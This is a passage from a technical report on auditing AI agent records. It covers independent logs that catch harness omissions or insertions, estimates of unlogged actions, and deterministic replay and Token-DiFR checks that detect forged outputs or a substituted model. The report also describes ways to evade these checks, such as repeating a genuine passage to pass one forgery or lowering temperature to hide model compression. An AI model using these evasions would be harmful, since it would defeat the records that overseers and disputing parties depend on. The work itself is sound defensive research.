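| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations mainly because it was more likely to label any record altered. Omissions were especially hard to detect. Sonnet labeled 7 of the 14 aider records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek labeled 8 of the 14 unfaithful, and 11 of 14 honest ones, so neither model could tell records with a missing reply from honest ones. Sonnet labeled all 14 records with the invented paragraph unfaithful, but DeepSeek labeled only 11 of them unfaithful, the same number as for honest records. When the researchers asked Sonnet only what had happened in the run, it quoted the invented paragraph as the agent's own report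 all 14 times.

An agent's own account is not a second log either. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared agents' reports with their logs in 5,115 sessions and found that the reports mentioned only about one in eleven actions. Much of the gap comes from the reports' brevity, since the median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. Even so, an investigator can't treat an action's absence from a report as evidence that it didn't happen.

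### A log the harness does not control

*Hearsay* addresses missing inputs with an independent log at two points that a harness cannot avoid. A proxy between the harness and the model saves every request and reply. Where the harness acts on the computer, a monitor logs every program that starts, its exit code (the number that indicates success or failure), and every file that changes. The log is append-only and hash-chained, and a public timestamping service signs its latest hash. In the strictest tests, the harness ran in an isolated network whose only way out was the proxy, and it had no permission to write the monitor's entries.

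A program then splits both logs into units and looks for units that appear in only one of them. Each unit is one passage of model text, the arguments of one tool call, or one tool result. If a unit is only in the independent log, the harness left it out, and if it is only in the harness's record, the harness invented or changed it. Splitting each record format takes 15 to 26 lines of code, and some formats need exemptions for text that a harness legitimately writes without sending it to the model.

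The comparison caught all 28 false aider records and also found a fault that nobody had planted in SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness. SWE-agent accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sends three in one reply, the harness rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In 28 runs with GPT-5.5, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls were missing from the records, affecting 19 runs. Of the missing calls, 21 were parallel calls, 14 contained an argument that the harness doesn't accept, and two remain unexplained.

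The missing rejections matter to a verifier as much as the missing calls. The harness sent the rejections to the model in the next request, so they were inputs. Anyone who replayed that call from the saved record would start from the wrong context, and the replay could fail even though the operator was honest. Of 365 unaltered records, the comparison found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

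### How well the comparison works

An auditor has only the disputed record, with no clean copy to compare it to, and needs rules prepared before the record arrived. Three further tests imitate this situation. Each altered record in them has one changed passage.

| Records | Changes found | Clean records wrongly flagged as containing invented or changed text |
|---|---|---|
| Five harnesses, run with DeepSeek V4 Pro | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 of 115 after wider exemptions |
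| Three harnesses, run with GPT-5.5 | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| The other two harnesses, run with GPT-5.5 later | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The single false alarm in the first row is not a fair measure, because the researchers widened the exemptions after reading some of those records. With the exemptions they had originally named, the program flagged 37 clean records, mostly because of a final tool result that the harness had recorded but never sent to the model. The researchers fixed all the rules for the other two rows before the runs began, so the zeros there are much stronger evidence. The zeros exclude 15 SWE-agent records in the second row, where the program correctly reported dropped calls. In the third row, it also reported shortened copies of long files in six records from another harness, cline.

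A program can also avoid false alarms by being too lenient. To rule this out, the researchers compared each of 199 clean records with the independent log of a different run, and the program flagged every one. Omissions matter most here, and the program found 43 of 44 in the first test and 29 of 30 in the second.

The researchers then gave a model the rules and the independent log and had it try to add one invented passage to each of 100 records without being caught. All 65 attempts with new text failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine passage succeeded, because the program checked only whether the passage had occurred. A forger could use this to make one approval look like two. After the first 50 attempts, the researchers tightened the rule so that a passage in the independent log could generally be used to confirm only one passage in the record. The new rule caught all 50 attempts in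 the second round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from cline.

The independent log has low overhead. The proxy added about a millisecond to each call. The log needs at least 1.08 times as much space as the records it checks, but it used 2.78 times as much in these tests because two harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step.

### What the independent log misses

The program tested in *Hearsay* does not compare prompts, which is the paper's most important limit for questions about inputs. The harness writes the prompts, and no outside party witnesses where their text came from. A supplier's message to a purchasing agent might well arrive in a prompt, so the program would not detect that the record contained an invented message or omitted a real one. The proxy saves complete requests, so a verifier could compare their full text with the record, but none of the reported success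 rates cover that comparison.

A harness can also falsify an input before it reaches either the model or the log, so the two still match. In fourteen runs, the researchers set a harness to change any failed test result to a pass, and the proxy logged the false result. Tests failed in eleven of those runs, and the monitor flagged all eleven because the test program's exit code still indicated failure. It flagged none of fourteen runs with a harness that did not alter results.

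The purchasing agent could not count on the same protection. If the harness changed an account number in the supplier database's answer, the lookup would still give a normal exit code. The proxy's log would correctly show which number reached the model, but only a signed receipt or a copy of the old database entry would show which number the database returned.

The last tool result of a run often doesn't go back to the model, so it doesn't pass through the proxy. If the harness changes that result in its record, the monitor can compare it only with the exit code. This matters in a dispute about what the agent did, but much less in one about what its model received.

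An operator that controls the independent log can rewrite it along with the harness's record, which leaves the model provider's copy as the only check. For the runs in the second row of the table, the researchers retrieved the provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls, and every one matched the proxy's log byte for byte. They fetched them within 24 hours, so an investigator who waits for a formal dispute may be too late. In the later runs with the other two harnesses, the provider returned copies of only 72 and 74 per cent of the calls, but all of those copies matched.

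All the runs were coding tasks of at most seven minutes. Nobody knows whether the comparison would do as well for an agent that works for days, summarises its own history and receives mail from many senders, since there would be much more to match.

### Taps on a data centre's cables

Cankaya and colleagues propose putting taps on a data centre's cables, which would amount to an independent log for the whole site. The verifier would hold only hashes of the traffic, while the operator would keep the original content and the encryption keys for any traffic that was still encrypted at the tap.

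When the verifier asks about a hash, the operator has to give the traffic behind it to a separate facility. The facility recomputes the hash and reruns the model without showing the verifier the text. The verifier can check a sample of the hashes instead of all of them. If the operator left the supplier's warning out of the traffic it handed over, the recomputed hash would not match the verifier's, which covers everything that crossed the cable.

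A government inspecting another country's data centre would not trust that country's computer chips, and that country would not trust the inspector's. The design uses passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre so that two parties receive the same signal, so neither side has to rely on the other's processor. The verifier uses its own hash processor. The operator copies that processor's output, recomputes the hashes from its own traffic, and confirms that the processor is sending nothing else. The hashes then pass through a device that the operator controls, and the verifier uses another splitter to check that the device has not changed them.

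Completeness then depends on physical inspection, since traffic through any cable without a tap would go unrecorded. The taps would also miss a document that an agent fetched from a database inside the same data centre. Cankaya and colleagues are working on taps for internal traffic. For 100,000 GPUs, they estimate that the operator would have to store up to 1,260 petabytes of traffic a year, on hard drives costing about €22.5 million at early 2026 prices. They estimate that this is under 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre.

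So far this is only a design. Cankaya and colleagues point to existing hardware for the individual parts, but nobody has tested the whole device. They expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

### When every log may be incomplete

Senders can make gaps in the log easier to see by numbering their messages. If the supplier includes a sequence number in each signed message to the manufacturer, a log that contains messages 17 and 19 but not 18 is missing a message. The investigator can't tell from the log whether message 20 was sent, so they also have to ask the supplier for its latest number.

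Where no common numbering exists, the overlap between two incomplete logs gives an estimate of what both missed. Suppose 80 actions appear in both logs, 10 only in the first and 16 only in the second. If the two logs lose records independently, the estimated number missing from both is

10 × 16 / 80 = 2.

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested this method on replayed agent sessions while repeatedly shutting down the programs that forwarded the logs. One set of records came from those programs and the other from the final state of the system, such as changed database entries and sent mail. The 95 per cent interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro had planned 300 runs but excluded 23, mostly because of timing faults on the laptop, and counting those as failures gives 269 of 300.

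The estimate can be badly wrong without any sign in the result. In a simulation where the logs lost 20 per cent more of the actions that left no trace in the final state, the interval contained the true number only 19 per cent of the time, and it was barely wider than before. An operator who hides one embarrassing message causes this kind of selective loss. The method is useful for estimating how unreliable an honest operator's logging is, but it cannot support a claim that the agent never received a particular warning.

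Sequence numbers handle selective loss better, but they fail when actions bypass the counter. In another of Theodoro's simulations, 5 per cent of the actions bypassed it, and the interval estimated from gaps in the numbers almost never contained the true value.

### Reconciling two logs and reporting a gap

An investigator with the harness's record and an independent log can proceed as follows.

1. Write down the claim before reading either log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* asks for the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. For an input, also state whether an extract or a summary counts as receipt.
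2. List every route by which text can reach the model, including subordinate agents and saved memories, and check that each one passes through the independent log. Compare the number of model calls in that log with the provider's usage statement.
3. Check the hash chain of each log against an anchor that the operator does not control.
4. Match the entries by an exact identifier where there is one. Two messages that both consist of the word "approved" have the same plain hash, so matching by content can hide the loss of one of them.
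5. Compare in both directions, and list separately what the harness left out and what it added or changed.
6. Repeat the comparison on a record known to be clean and against the log of a different run. The first should give almost no differences and the second a great many.
7. Look for innocent explanations of each remaining difference, such as a crash, a shortened file or another user of the same account.
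8. Give one of the three verdicts. If it is "undecidable", name the record that would settle the matter and who might still have it.

For the supplier's warning, the finding might read: "Whether the model received the warning is undecidable from the available records. The mail gateway delivered it to the agent's mailbox at 16:20 on 2 March, but the harness's record has no entry for it. The provider billed for 34 model calls between then and the payment. The proxy logged 31 of them, and none of those 31 contains the warning or a summary of it. The provider's copies of the other three calls would show whether the model received it." The investigator should report the three unlogged calls as a separate record-keeping fault, whatever the copies contain.

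## Running the model again on the checked input

Suppose the investigator has recovered the whole context of the payment call, and every part of it matches its commitment. In the record, the model's output is an order for €48,200. The investigator can then run the declared model on that context to check whether it produces the same output. An exact replay requires identical results, while a tolerant replay allows for small numerical differences, which honest operators often cannot avoid.

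### What has to be the same

| What has to match | Needed for | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (the model's learned numbers), in the precision the operator used | Any replay | Compressing each weight from 16 bits to 4 changes the scores |
| Tokenizer and chat template | Any replay | They decide which tokens the model reads |
| Sampling code, settings and seed | Any replay | They decide which token the software picks |
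| Kernels and library versions | Exact replay | They set the order in which the GPU adds numbers |
| GPU model | Exact replay | Different generations of chip round differently |
| Parallel layout | Exact replay | Splitting a layer across two GPUs changes the order of addition |
| Batch size at every pass | Exact replay with ordinary kernels | It can change which kernel the software uses |

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a GPU, the type of chip that runs most language models. The batch size is the number of requests the server processes together. Cankaya (2026) compared several of these influences in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* and found that numerical precision and the format of compressed weights had the largest effect. The code for attention, the step that relates each token to earlier ones, had the next largest effect,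 followed by the GPU model. Batch size and parallel layout had smaller effects.

A seed is useless without the code that turns it into random numbers. The earlier example drew one number between 0 and 1 and compared it with the probability of "pay". As Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, explain, most modern serving software instead draws a random number *g<sub>i</sub>* for every candidate token and picks the token with the highest value of

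*z<sub>i</sub>* + *T* · *g<sub>i</sub>*,

where *z<sub>i</sub>* is the token's score and *T* the temperature. Suppose "pay" has a score of 2 and draws −0.3, while "hold" has a score of 1 and draws 1.2. At temperature 1 the totals are 1.7 and 2.2, so the agent holds the invoice. At temperature 0.5 they are 1.85 and 1.6, so it pays. An investigator whose software used the single-draw method could start from the right seed and still get the wrong token.

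The version of the sampling code matters too. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug in Anthropic's service that went undetected for weeks and kept the model's most likely tokens from being sampled. If the investigator replayed a call from that period with the corrected software, an honest record could fail the check.

### Why the same input can give different outputs

Computers store fractional numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition. BF16, a common format for model weights, keeps eight binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only the even whole numbers. The result of adding 256, 1 and 1 then depends on where one starts:

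(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, because 257 rounds to 256 both times, but

256 + (1 + 1) = 258.

GPUs usually add in a more precise format and round to BF16 afterwards, so the real differences are much smaller. But a large model performs billions of additions for every token, and a tiny difference can reverse the order of two tokens with nearly equal scores.

To save time, a GPU splits long sums among many small processors and then combines the partial results. The software chooses how to split them based on the amount of work, which depends on the batch size. The GPU may therefore group the additions for the same request differently when the server is busy than when it is nearly idle.

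In 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines sent one prompt 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, and got 80 different answers, even though it had set the temperature to 0, which removes random sampling. All the answers were identical through the 102nd token. At the 103rd, 992 runs produced one token and eight produced another. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes the variation to changes in batch size as the load on the server changed.

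Cankaya's tests support this explanation. With the hardware, software and batch size fixed, repeated runs gave bit-for-bit identical results. Results changed with the number of other requests in the batch, but never with their content. The one exception to this repeatability was a kernel that used atomic additions, in which processors add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Recording the settings would not make such a run repeatable. Cankaya found atomic additions only in some kernels for models with integer-compressed weights.

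In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) tested how far the effect of one changed token spreads. They ran 350 requests one at a time on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, and then repeated them on a busy server. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, but most answers had almost no matching stretch after it. An investigator who compares a fresh answer with the original may therefore find hundreds of differences, all caused by one near-tie between two tokens.

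### Kernels that ignore the batch size

Thinking Machines fixed this with batch-invariant kernels, which add each request's numbers in the same order no matter how many other requests are in the batch. With these kernels, all 1,000 runs gave the same answer.

The overhead of deterministic inference depends heavily on the implementation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an overhead of 34 per cent for the deterministic mode of SGLang, a widely used serving program, compared with 61.5 per cent for Thinking Machines' version. Gond and colleagues measured a larger slowdown in SGLang, from 931 tokens a second for eleven ordinary requests to 415 when one of the eleven needed a deterministic answer, because the whole batch then had to use the slower kernels.

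*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of large Chinese open-weight models, describes a faster set of batch-invariant kernels. Ordinary attention kernels often split one long sequence among several processors, which changes the order of addition. *DeepSeek-V4* uses one kernel that keeps each sequence on a single processor and another that spreads it over several but adds in the same order. The report calls the overhead for generating tokens negligible, but its account of the kernels gives no measurements. *DeepSeek-V4* also replaces NVIDIA's standard matrix multiplication library, which is not batch-invariant, and reports that the replacement is as fast as the usual method in most major cases.

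A deterministic mode does not guarantee exact replay. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the modes in SGLang and in vLLM, another popular serving program. The tests varied the batch size, how the server divided a long prompt, whether it used cached results, and whether the model read the tokens all at once or generated them one by one. They compared the full set of scores bit by bit. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four deterministic configurations passed every test. On Gemma 3 4B, another small model, all four failed in every category. Some kernels gave the same results at different batch sizes but different results when something else changed.

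Qin and colleagues built their own serving program, Vosti, and used proof-checking software to verify that none of these variations should affect its scores. Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. It generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes but was slower than SGLang's deterministic modes. The proof covers only repeatability, so a program that always output the same meaningless token would also satisfy it. The guarantee doesn't extend to a different GPU or compiler.

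An operator who needs replay for only a few calls can avoid slowing down the rest. In Gond and colleagues' method, the server generates tokens with its ordinary fast kernels. It then runs the latest 32 to 64 tokens through the model again in a batch of fixed size, so the order of addition is always the same. If a token differs, the server rolls back to the last one that matched and continues from there. It releases tokens to the user only after this check. More than half of the requests needed no rollback. A manufacturer could use this method for calls that can lead to a payment and run the agent's other work at full speed.

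### Fixed hardware

*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) combines batch-invariant kernels with a requirement that every operator and verifier use the same GPU type, driver and packaged software. If someone challenges a result, verifiers rerun the request and compare the outputs byte for byte. An operator whose output doesn't match loses a deposit.

They ran 1,000 prompts on two machines with NVIDIA H100 chips. Across 10,000 runs, every hash of the prompt, scores and tokens matched, including in tests where the batch size varied by 20 per cent. Their kernels added 1.8 per cent to the time for a whole request. This is far below the other figures, but they measured it with a batch of eight on a small serving program, so the overhead might be higher on a large service. During testing, they traced some mismatches to faulty memory chips and fixed the problem by turning on error correction.

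None of the hashes matched between an H100 and the older A100, although the scores differed by only about 10<sup>−7</sup>. Including the scores in the hash makes the test very strict. The tokens may well have been the same in many of those runs, and a separate hash of the tokens would have shown whether they were.

The investigator doesn't need the operator's actual machine. In Cankaya's tests, different A100 cards from two cloud companies gave identical results, and so did two versions of the H100 and the newer H200, which has the same kind of arithmetic unit. But a dispute may reach court years after the call, when chips of that generation are hard to rent.

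### Predicting a GPU's rounding on a CPU

Cankaya's June 2026 paper removes the need for a matching GPU by using an emulator that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates every rounding step of the original chip. An A100, for example, adds eight products to a running total at a time and cuts off digits that fall outside a fixed window, so the emulator does the same. For functions that the chip approximates in hardware, Cankaya ran every possible input on a real GPU and saved the outputs in tables, one of which takes up 4 GB.

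The emulator also has to combine partial sums in the same order as the software. Cankaya catalogued which kernel NVIDIA's library uses for each matrix size. The operator can then run its usual software at full speed, as long as it records the hardware and software versions, the parallel layout, and the batch size at each pass, which is a single whole number. If the server reads prompts and generates tokens in the same pass, it also has to record each sequence's length and what the server was doing with it.

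Cankaya tested the emulator on Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights. The attention block matched in all 71 million values compared on an A100, and the model's other main type of block matched exactly on four types of GPU. The complete model matched on an A100 for inputs of 32 and 250 tokens. On an H100 with an input of 100 tokens, 38 per cent of the values from one step differed, because NVIDIA's library used a proprietary kernel that the emulator does not cover.

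These results make the method promising but not yet ready for the invoice dispute. A 50,000-token context is 200 times as long as the longest input on which Cankaya tested the complete model. Most of the largest models also use a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only part of the network. Cankaya found no new kind of arithmetic in one such design, but the emulator does not support that design yet.

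### Checking a recorded output in one pass

The investigator can check an answer without generating it again. Generating 1,000 tokens takes about 1,000 passes, but in a dispute all the tokens are already in the record. The investigator

1. joins the recorded output to the end of the checked context,
2. runs the model once over the whole sequence,
3. reads off the scores at each position where the model had to pick an output token, and
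4. applies the recorded temperature and seed to see whether the software would have picked the recorded token.

One pass is enough because the scores at each position depend only on the tokens up to that point. If the recorded token matches the model's pick at every position, a fresh run with the same arithmetic would give the same answer. If one token differs, the check still works for later tokens because the model reads the recorded token instead of its own pick. The investigator then sees one difference, whereas a fresh run might have produced hundreds.

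Reading a token is also faster than generating one, because the GPU can read many tokens at once and doesn't have to load all the weights again for each. Karvonen and colleagues put the speedup at three to five times, while Gond and colleagues put it at ten to a hundred. The gap is largest on a server with few requests, where each pass generates only a few tokens.

Suppose the purchasing agent's context has 50,000 tokens, its output has 1,000, and each token uses 100 billion of the model's weights. With Cankaya's formula of two operations per weight and token, the check takes

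2 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 51,000 ≈ 1.0 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations.

The formula leaves out the part of attention that grows with the length of the context. For a conventional model with *L* layers of width *d* and a sequence of *n* tokens, that part takes about 2*Ldn*<sup>2</sup> operations. With 80 layers of width 8,192, it adds 3.4 × 10<sup>15</sup>, for a total of about 1.4 × 10<sup>16</sup>. A GPU that sustains 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second would finish in 34 seconds. Renting the GPU for that long at $3 an hour costs about three cents, although a model this large needs several GPUs to hold it.

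The emulator would take longer. Cankaya assumes a processor that sustains about 1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second and expects emulation to need at least ten times as many operations. One such processor would take well over two hours for this call, but that processor time would still cost little compared with the €48,200 in dispute.

Checking in one pass saves less money here than the faster reading speed suggests, because the model has to read the 50,000-token context either way. If generating a token costs as much as reading three to five, a fresh run costs as much as reading 53,000 to 55,000 tokens. The check costs as much as reading 51,000, a saving of only 4 to 7 per cent. With a 1,000-token context and a 50,000-token output, the check would cost about a third to a fifth as much as a fresh run.

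One-pass checking may not give an exact replay, because many serving programs use different kernels for reading and for generating, and the scores may differ slightly even on the same machine. Qin and colleagues compared 384 pairs of scores per configuration. On Llama 3.1 8B, SGLang's deterministic mode matched all 384 with one attention kernel and three with another. vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the documentation for that program's deterministic mode, lists the models its developers have validated and exempts one of them from the comparison between reading and generating.

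If the two don't match, the investigator can feed in the recorded tokens one at a time with the original kernels and batch size. Cankaya used this method for generated text. It keeps the comparison exact but requires running 1,000 passes again. Otherwise, the investigator has to accept small differences and set a threshold for them.

### Agents that take many steps

A payment may result from dozens of model calls with tool calls in between. If the investigator restarts the purchasing agent on its original task, the agent will query the supplier database as it is now. The supplier may have corrected its account number since March, in which case the agent will pay the right account and the investigator won't learn why it paid the wrong one then.

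*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) distinguishes such a live rerun from a controlled replay, in which the tools give fixed responses. In an investigation, those responses have to come from the record, and the investigator has to check their hashes first. An agent that is free to act may still make a tool call that it didn't make the first time, so Khatchadourian requires a rule for calls that have no recorded response.

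The investigator can keep a mismatch in one model call from affecting later calls by replaying each call separately from its own recorded context. If call 12 gives a different result, call 13 still starts from what the model received in March. The investigator can then see which calls differ from the record.

Replaying a run can take little computation. Suppose an agent makes 200 calls and each adds 2,000 tokens to the context. Checking every call separately means processing about 40 million tokens. If the harness only appended text, the last context contains all the earlier ones, and one pass over its 400,000 tokens can check the whole run. The investigator has to start a new pass each time the harness summarised or removed something.

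Free reruns do show how much an agent's behaviour varies. Khatchadourian analysed 2,957 runs of agents on invented financial cases. Claude Sonnet 4 handled 50 cases of faulty data three times each. It reached the same decision all three times in 84 per cent of the cases, but called the same tools in the same order in only 26 per cent. In one case, involving a negative trade price, all three runs quarantined the record but only one also called the tool for alerting a person, a difference that an investigator would have missed by comparing only the decisions.

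Conversely, in three cases the open-weight model GPT-OSS 20B called the same tools in the same order every time but reached different decisions. The measured agreement on decisions may also be too high, because the test software entered a default decision whenever it couldn't find one in the model's answer, and the logs don't show when it did so.

### Replay that never runs the model

Some agent software replays a run by reusing the model's saved responses. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes one such system, ActiveGraph, which saves each response under a hash of the request's messages, model name, tool definitions and required output format. During a replay, the agent's program runs again, and any request whose hash is in the log gets the saved response without a call to the model.

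ActiveGraph has two modes. In permissive mode, if a request has changed, for example because a developer edited the prompt, the software sends it to the model as a new call. In strict mode, the software compares the new run with the log event by event and stops at the first difference. Nakajima's demonstration analyzes three companies as possible investments, using 103 model calls and 48 tool calls. Replaying it takes under 30 seconds and produces an identical log.

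A successful strict replay proves that the program around the model is reproducible, but it doesn't test the model. Nakajima calls it a proof that the run is reproducible, which is true only of the program. If the manufacturer replaced the model's answer in the log with an invented one and made the later entries consistent with it, the program would receive the invented answer and repeat the same actions, and the replay would pass. Only running the model again would reveal that it doesn't give that answer.

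Cached replay is still useful because it can show that the declared harness did not build the recorded context, which replaying the model cannot do. Suppose the harness's declared code passes on the supplier's whole invoice, but in March someone ran a modified version that cut off the last page. Replaying the model on the recorded context will succeed, because the model did receive the shorter text. If the investigator instead gives the original invoice to the declared code, that code will assemble a longer request with a different hash, and strict replay will stop at the mismatch.

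### Models that only the provider can run

A company that rents its model from a provider doesn't have the weights, so it can only send the provider the same context again and trust that the same model answers.

EigenAI shows what a hosted service could return to make replay possible. Each response includes the seed, a fingerprint of the software package, GPU type and driver, hashes of the request and output, and the operator's signature. Alves and colleagues kept the request format that OpenAI's customers already use, so developers need to change little. They leave signed records of calls to outside tools for future work.

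This information is still needed when the temperature is set to 0. Khatchadourian's agents requested temperature 0 from Google's Gemini Flash, but they reached the same decision in all three runs on only 34 of 50 compliance cases. Running the model locally with a fixed seed doesn't guarantee the same decision either. With temperature 0 and seed 42, Qwen 2.5 7B made the same decision eight times on each of the 50 cases, but GPT-OSS 20B did so on only 43. These were whole agent runs, so one changed token early in a run could affect every later step.

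The settings in the log may also be wrong. Khatchadourian's software recorded temperature 0 for its calls to Anthropic's models, although its requests omitted the temperature, so the provider's default applied. An investigator who trusted the log would have replayed those calls at the wrong setting. The harness should therefore save each request as sent.

Terms on seeds, model versions and retirement vary between providers and change over time, so an operator should save the documentation that applied on the date of each call. The table shows how each restriction would affect a later replay.

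| Restriction | What it prevents | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| No seed available | Exact replay above temperature 0 | Asking how likely the recorded tokens were |
| Temperature hidden or fixed by the provider | Repeating the choice of tokens from an unknown setting | Replay by the provider, if it kept the setting |
| Reasoning hidden or returned only as a summary | Outside replay of the full output | Replay by the provider, if it kept the reasoning |
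| Model name that can refer to a newer version | Knowing which weights to test | Replay by the provider, if it logged the exact version |
| Model retired | Sending the call again | Replay by anyone who still has the weights |

Hidden reasoning is a bigger obstacle than a missing seed. Suppose the model wrote 5,000 tokens of reasoning before its 300-token payment order. The order depends on that reasoning, so an investigator who appends the order directly to the context will be testing a sequence the model never processed, and an honest output could look wrong. Without the seed, the investigator has weaker evidence but can still test the right sequence.

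Replay becomes impossible for everyone only if the weights are lost. But customers can no longer replay a run themselves once the provider retires the model, unless the provider shares the weights, so the retirement date is in practice their deadline. If a payment is made in March, the model is retired in August, and the supplier complains in October, the manufacturer has to rely on the provider's help. The manufacturer can reduce this risk by replaying the runs behind large payments soon after they are made, or by signing a contract that requires the provider to keep the weights and serving software for a set period.

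An open-weight model avoids most of these problems, even when another company hosts it. The manufacturer can keep its own copy of the weights. Karvonen and colleagues point out that it can then check, without the host's cooperation, any answer produced at temperature 0. Such checks are worth making before there is a dispute. The developer of Kimi K2, an open-weight model, compared companies that hosted it and found that the tool calls from some were only 61 to 72 per cent similar to those from its own version.

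## Deciding whether the replay matches

If the operator recorded the hardware, software and batch sizes, the investigator can require the replay to give identical results. The comparison is then pass or fail, as Cankaya points out, and the operator can't blame a mismatch on rounding. Without those details, honest operators would sometimes fail the same test. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which proposes checking model runs by proving a few randomly chosen parts, reports that four of 20 repeat runs on a GPU gave different tokens from the first run on the same input.

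The investigator therefore usually needs a measure of how much the results differ and a threshold for how much difference to accept. The choice of measure depends on what the investigator has.

| Measure | What the investigator needs | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | The weights, the sampling code and the seed | Whether the software would have picked each recorded token |
| Cross-entropy | The weights | How likely the model finds the recorded tokens |
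| Activation fingerprints | The weights, and fingerprints saved during the original run | Whether the model computes the same internal values |
| Text similarity | A way to send the model the same input again | Whether a new answer resembles the recorded one |

### Scoring each token under the same seed

Token-DiFR, short for "token divergence from reference", is the measure that Karvonen and colleagues recommend by default. In a one-pass check with the recorded seed, it measures how far each recorded token is from being the software's pick. Let *r* be the recorded token and *v* the token that the investigator's software would pick. With *z* for a token's score, *g* for its random number and *T* for the temperature, the margin is

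*δ* = (*z<sub>v</sub>* + *T* · *g<sub>v</sub>*) − (*z<sub>r</sub>* + *T* · *g<sub>r</sub>*).

If the two tokens are the same, *δ* is 0. Otherwise it shows how clearly the investigator's software prefers its own pick.

In the earlier example at temperature 1, "pay" had a total of 1.7 and "hold" had 2.2, so the software picked "hold". If the record contains "pay", then *δ* = 2.2 − 1.7 = 0.5. If the totals had been 2.199 and 2.2, *δ* would be 0.001, which rounding could easily explain.

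Whether a margin of 0.5 is suspicious depends on the margins that honest runs of that model produce. On Llama 3.1 8B, only about one honest token in a thousand had a margin above 0.12. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, about one honest token in a hundred had a margin above 0.61 when the original run used an A100 and the check used an H200. An honest 300-token answer would contain about three such tokens, so a margin of 0.5 would be weak evidence of cheating.

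Serving software often excludes unlikely tokens before it picks one. If the investigator's run excludes the recorded token, *δ* is infinite, so Karvonen and colleagues cap it at a fixed maximum. They then average the margins over many tokens and compare the result with the averages from honest runs.

The tests covered three open-weight models on 2,000 prompts, with answers of up to 512 tokens. The honest runs varied the GPU, the parallel layout and the serving program. Each faulty run changed one thing that matters, such as the seed. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. Cross-entropy is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives each recorded token, so it rises as these probabilities fall.

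| Run | Tokens that match | Average margin | Cross-entropy | Recorded tokens the check excludes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, same setup | 99% | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.04% |
| Honest, other serving program | 99% | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.05% |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 92% | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.92% |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 97% | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.85% |
| Wrong seed | 76% | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.04% |

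Karvonen and colleagues report that honest runs typically match on over 98 per cent of tokens. Replaying with the wrong seed still gives a match rate of 76 per cent here and 85 per cent on Qwen3-30B-A3B, because much of any text is so predictable that the random numbers hardly affect which token is chosen. A match rate of 85 per cent is therefore no reassurance that the run was honest.

The AUC measures how well the averages separate honest from faulty runs. It is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty batch of tokens looks worse than a randomly chosen honest one, so random guessing would score 0.5. For 4-bit compression on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the AUC with 300 tokens is 0.9993, or 0.977 when only thresholds with a false positive rate below 1 per cent are counted. With 30 tokens, the two figures fall to 0.87 and 0.61. A short payment order therefore has too little text to show that a host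 compressed the model, but the investigator can pool many orders from the same week.

Differences in hardware and software make matching harder. When both sides used the same setup, 99.9 per cent of Qwen3-30B-A3B's tokens matched. When an honest run used another serving program, the rate fell to 95 per cent and the average margin rose to 0.06, slightly above the 0.05 for 4-bit compression. An investigator who applied a single threshold to average margins could therefore accuse the honest operator and clear one who used 4-bit compression. Karvonen and colleagues left that serving program out of their main honest baseline, and they say users should decide whether to accept such differences. Even without it, they could not reliably detect the small temperature change from the average margin of 10,000 tokens.

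*IMMACULATE* (2026), a framework for auditing hosted models, is based on the idea that honest numerical error has a stable, predictable distribution, and that a substituted model produces errors that noticeably depart from it. The Qwen results suggest that the distribution is stable within a given setup but has to be measured again for each new one. The investigator should therefore first generate honest runs on the operator's declared setup and use them to set the threshold.

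### When nobody recorded the seed

Without a seed, the investigator can use only cross-entropy, which needs about five to ten times as many tokens as Token-DiFR to detect compression. A dishonest host can also defeat this test by lowering the temperature, because compression makes the text more surprising to the original model and a lower temperature makes it less surprising. When Karvonen and colleagues lowered a compressed model's temperature until its average cross-entropy matched the honest model's, the test did little better than chance. Token-DiFR still detected the compression, because the seed determines nearly every token and leaves the host far less freedom.

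At temperature 0, both measures work without a seed, but a host could cheat by serving the proper model only to customers who ask for that setting.

### One changed digit in a long answer

Averaging the margins over all tokens can obscure the one change that matters in a dispute. Suppose the model writes a 300-token payment order and the harness changes one digit of the account number. In a one-pass check, the other 299 tokens may all still match. If they do, and the changed digit has a margin of 9, the average is 9/300 = 0.03, which is half the average that an honest run of Qwen3-30B-A3B can produce.

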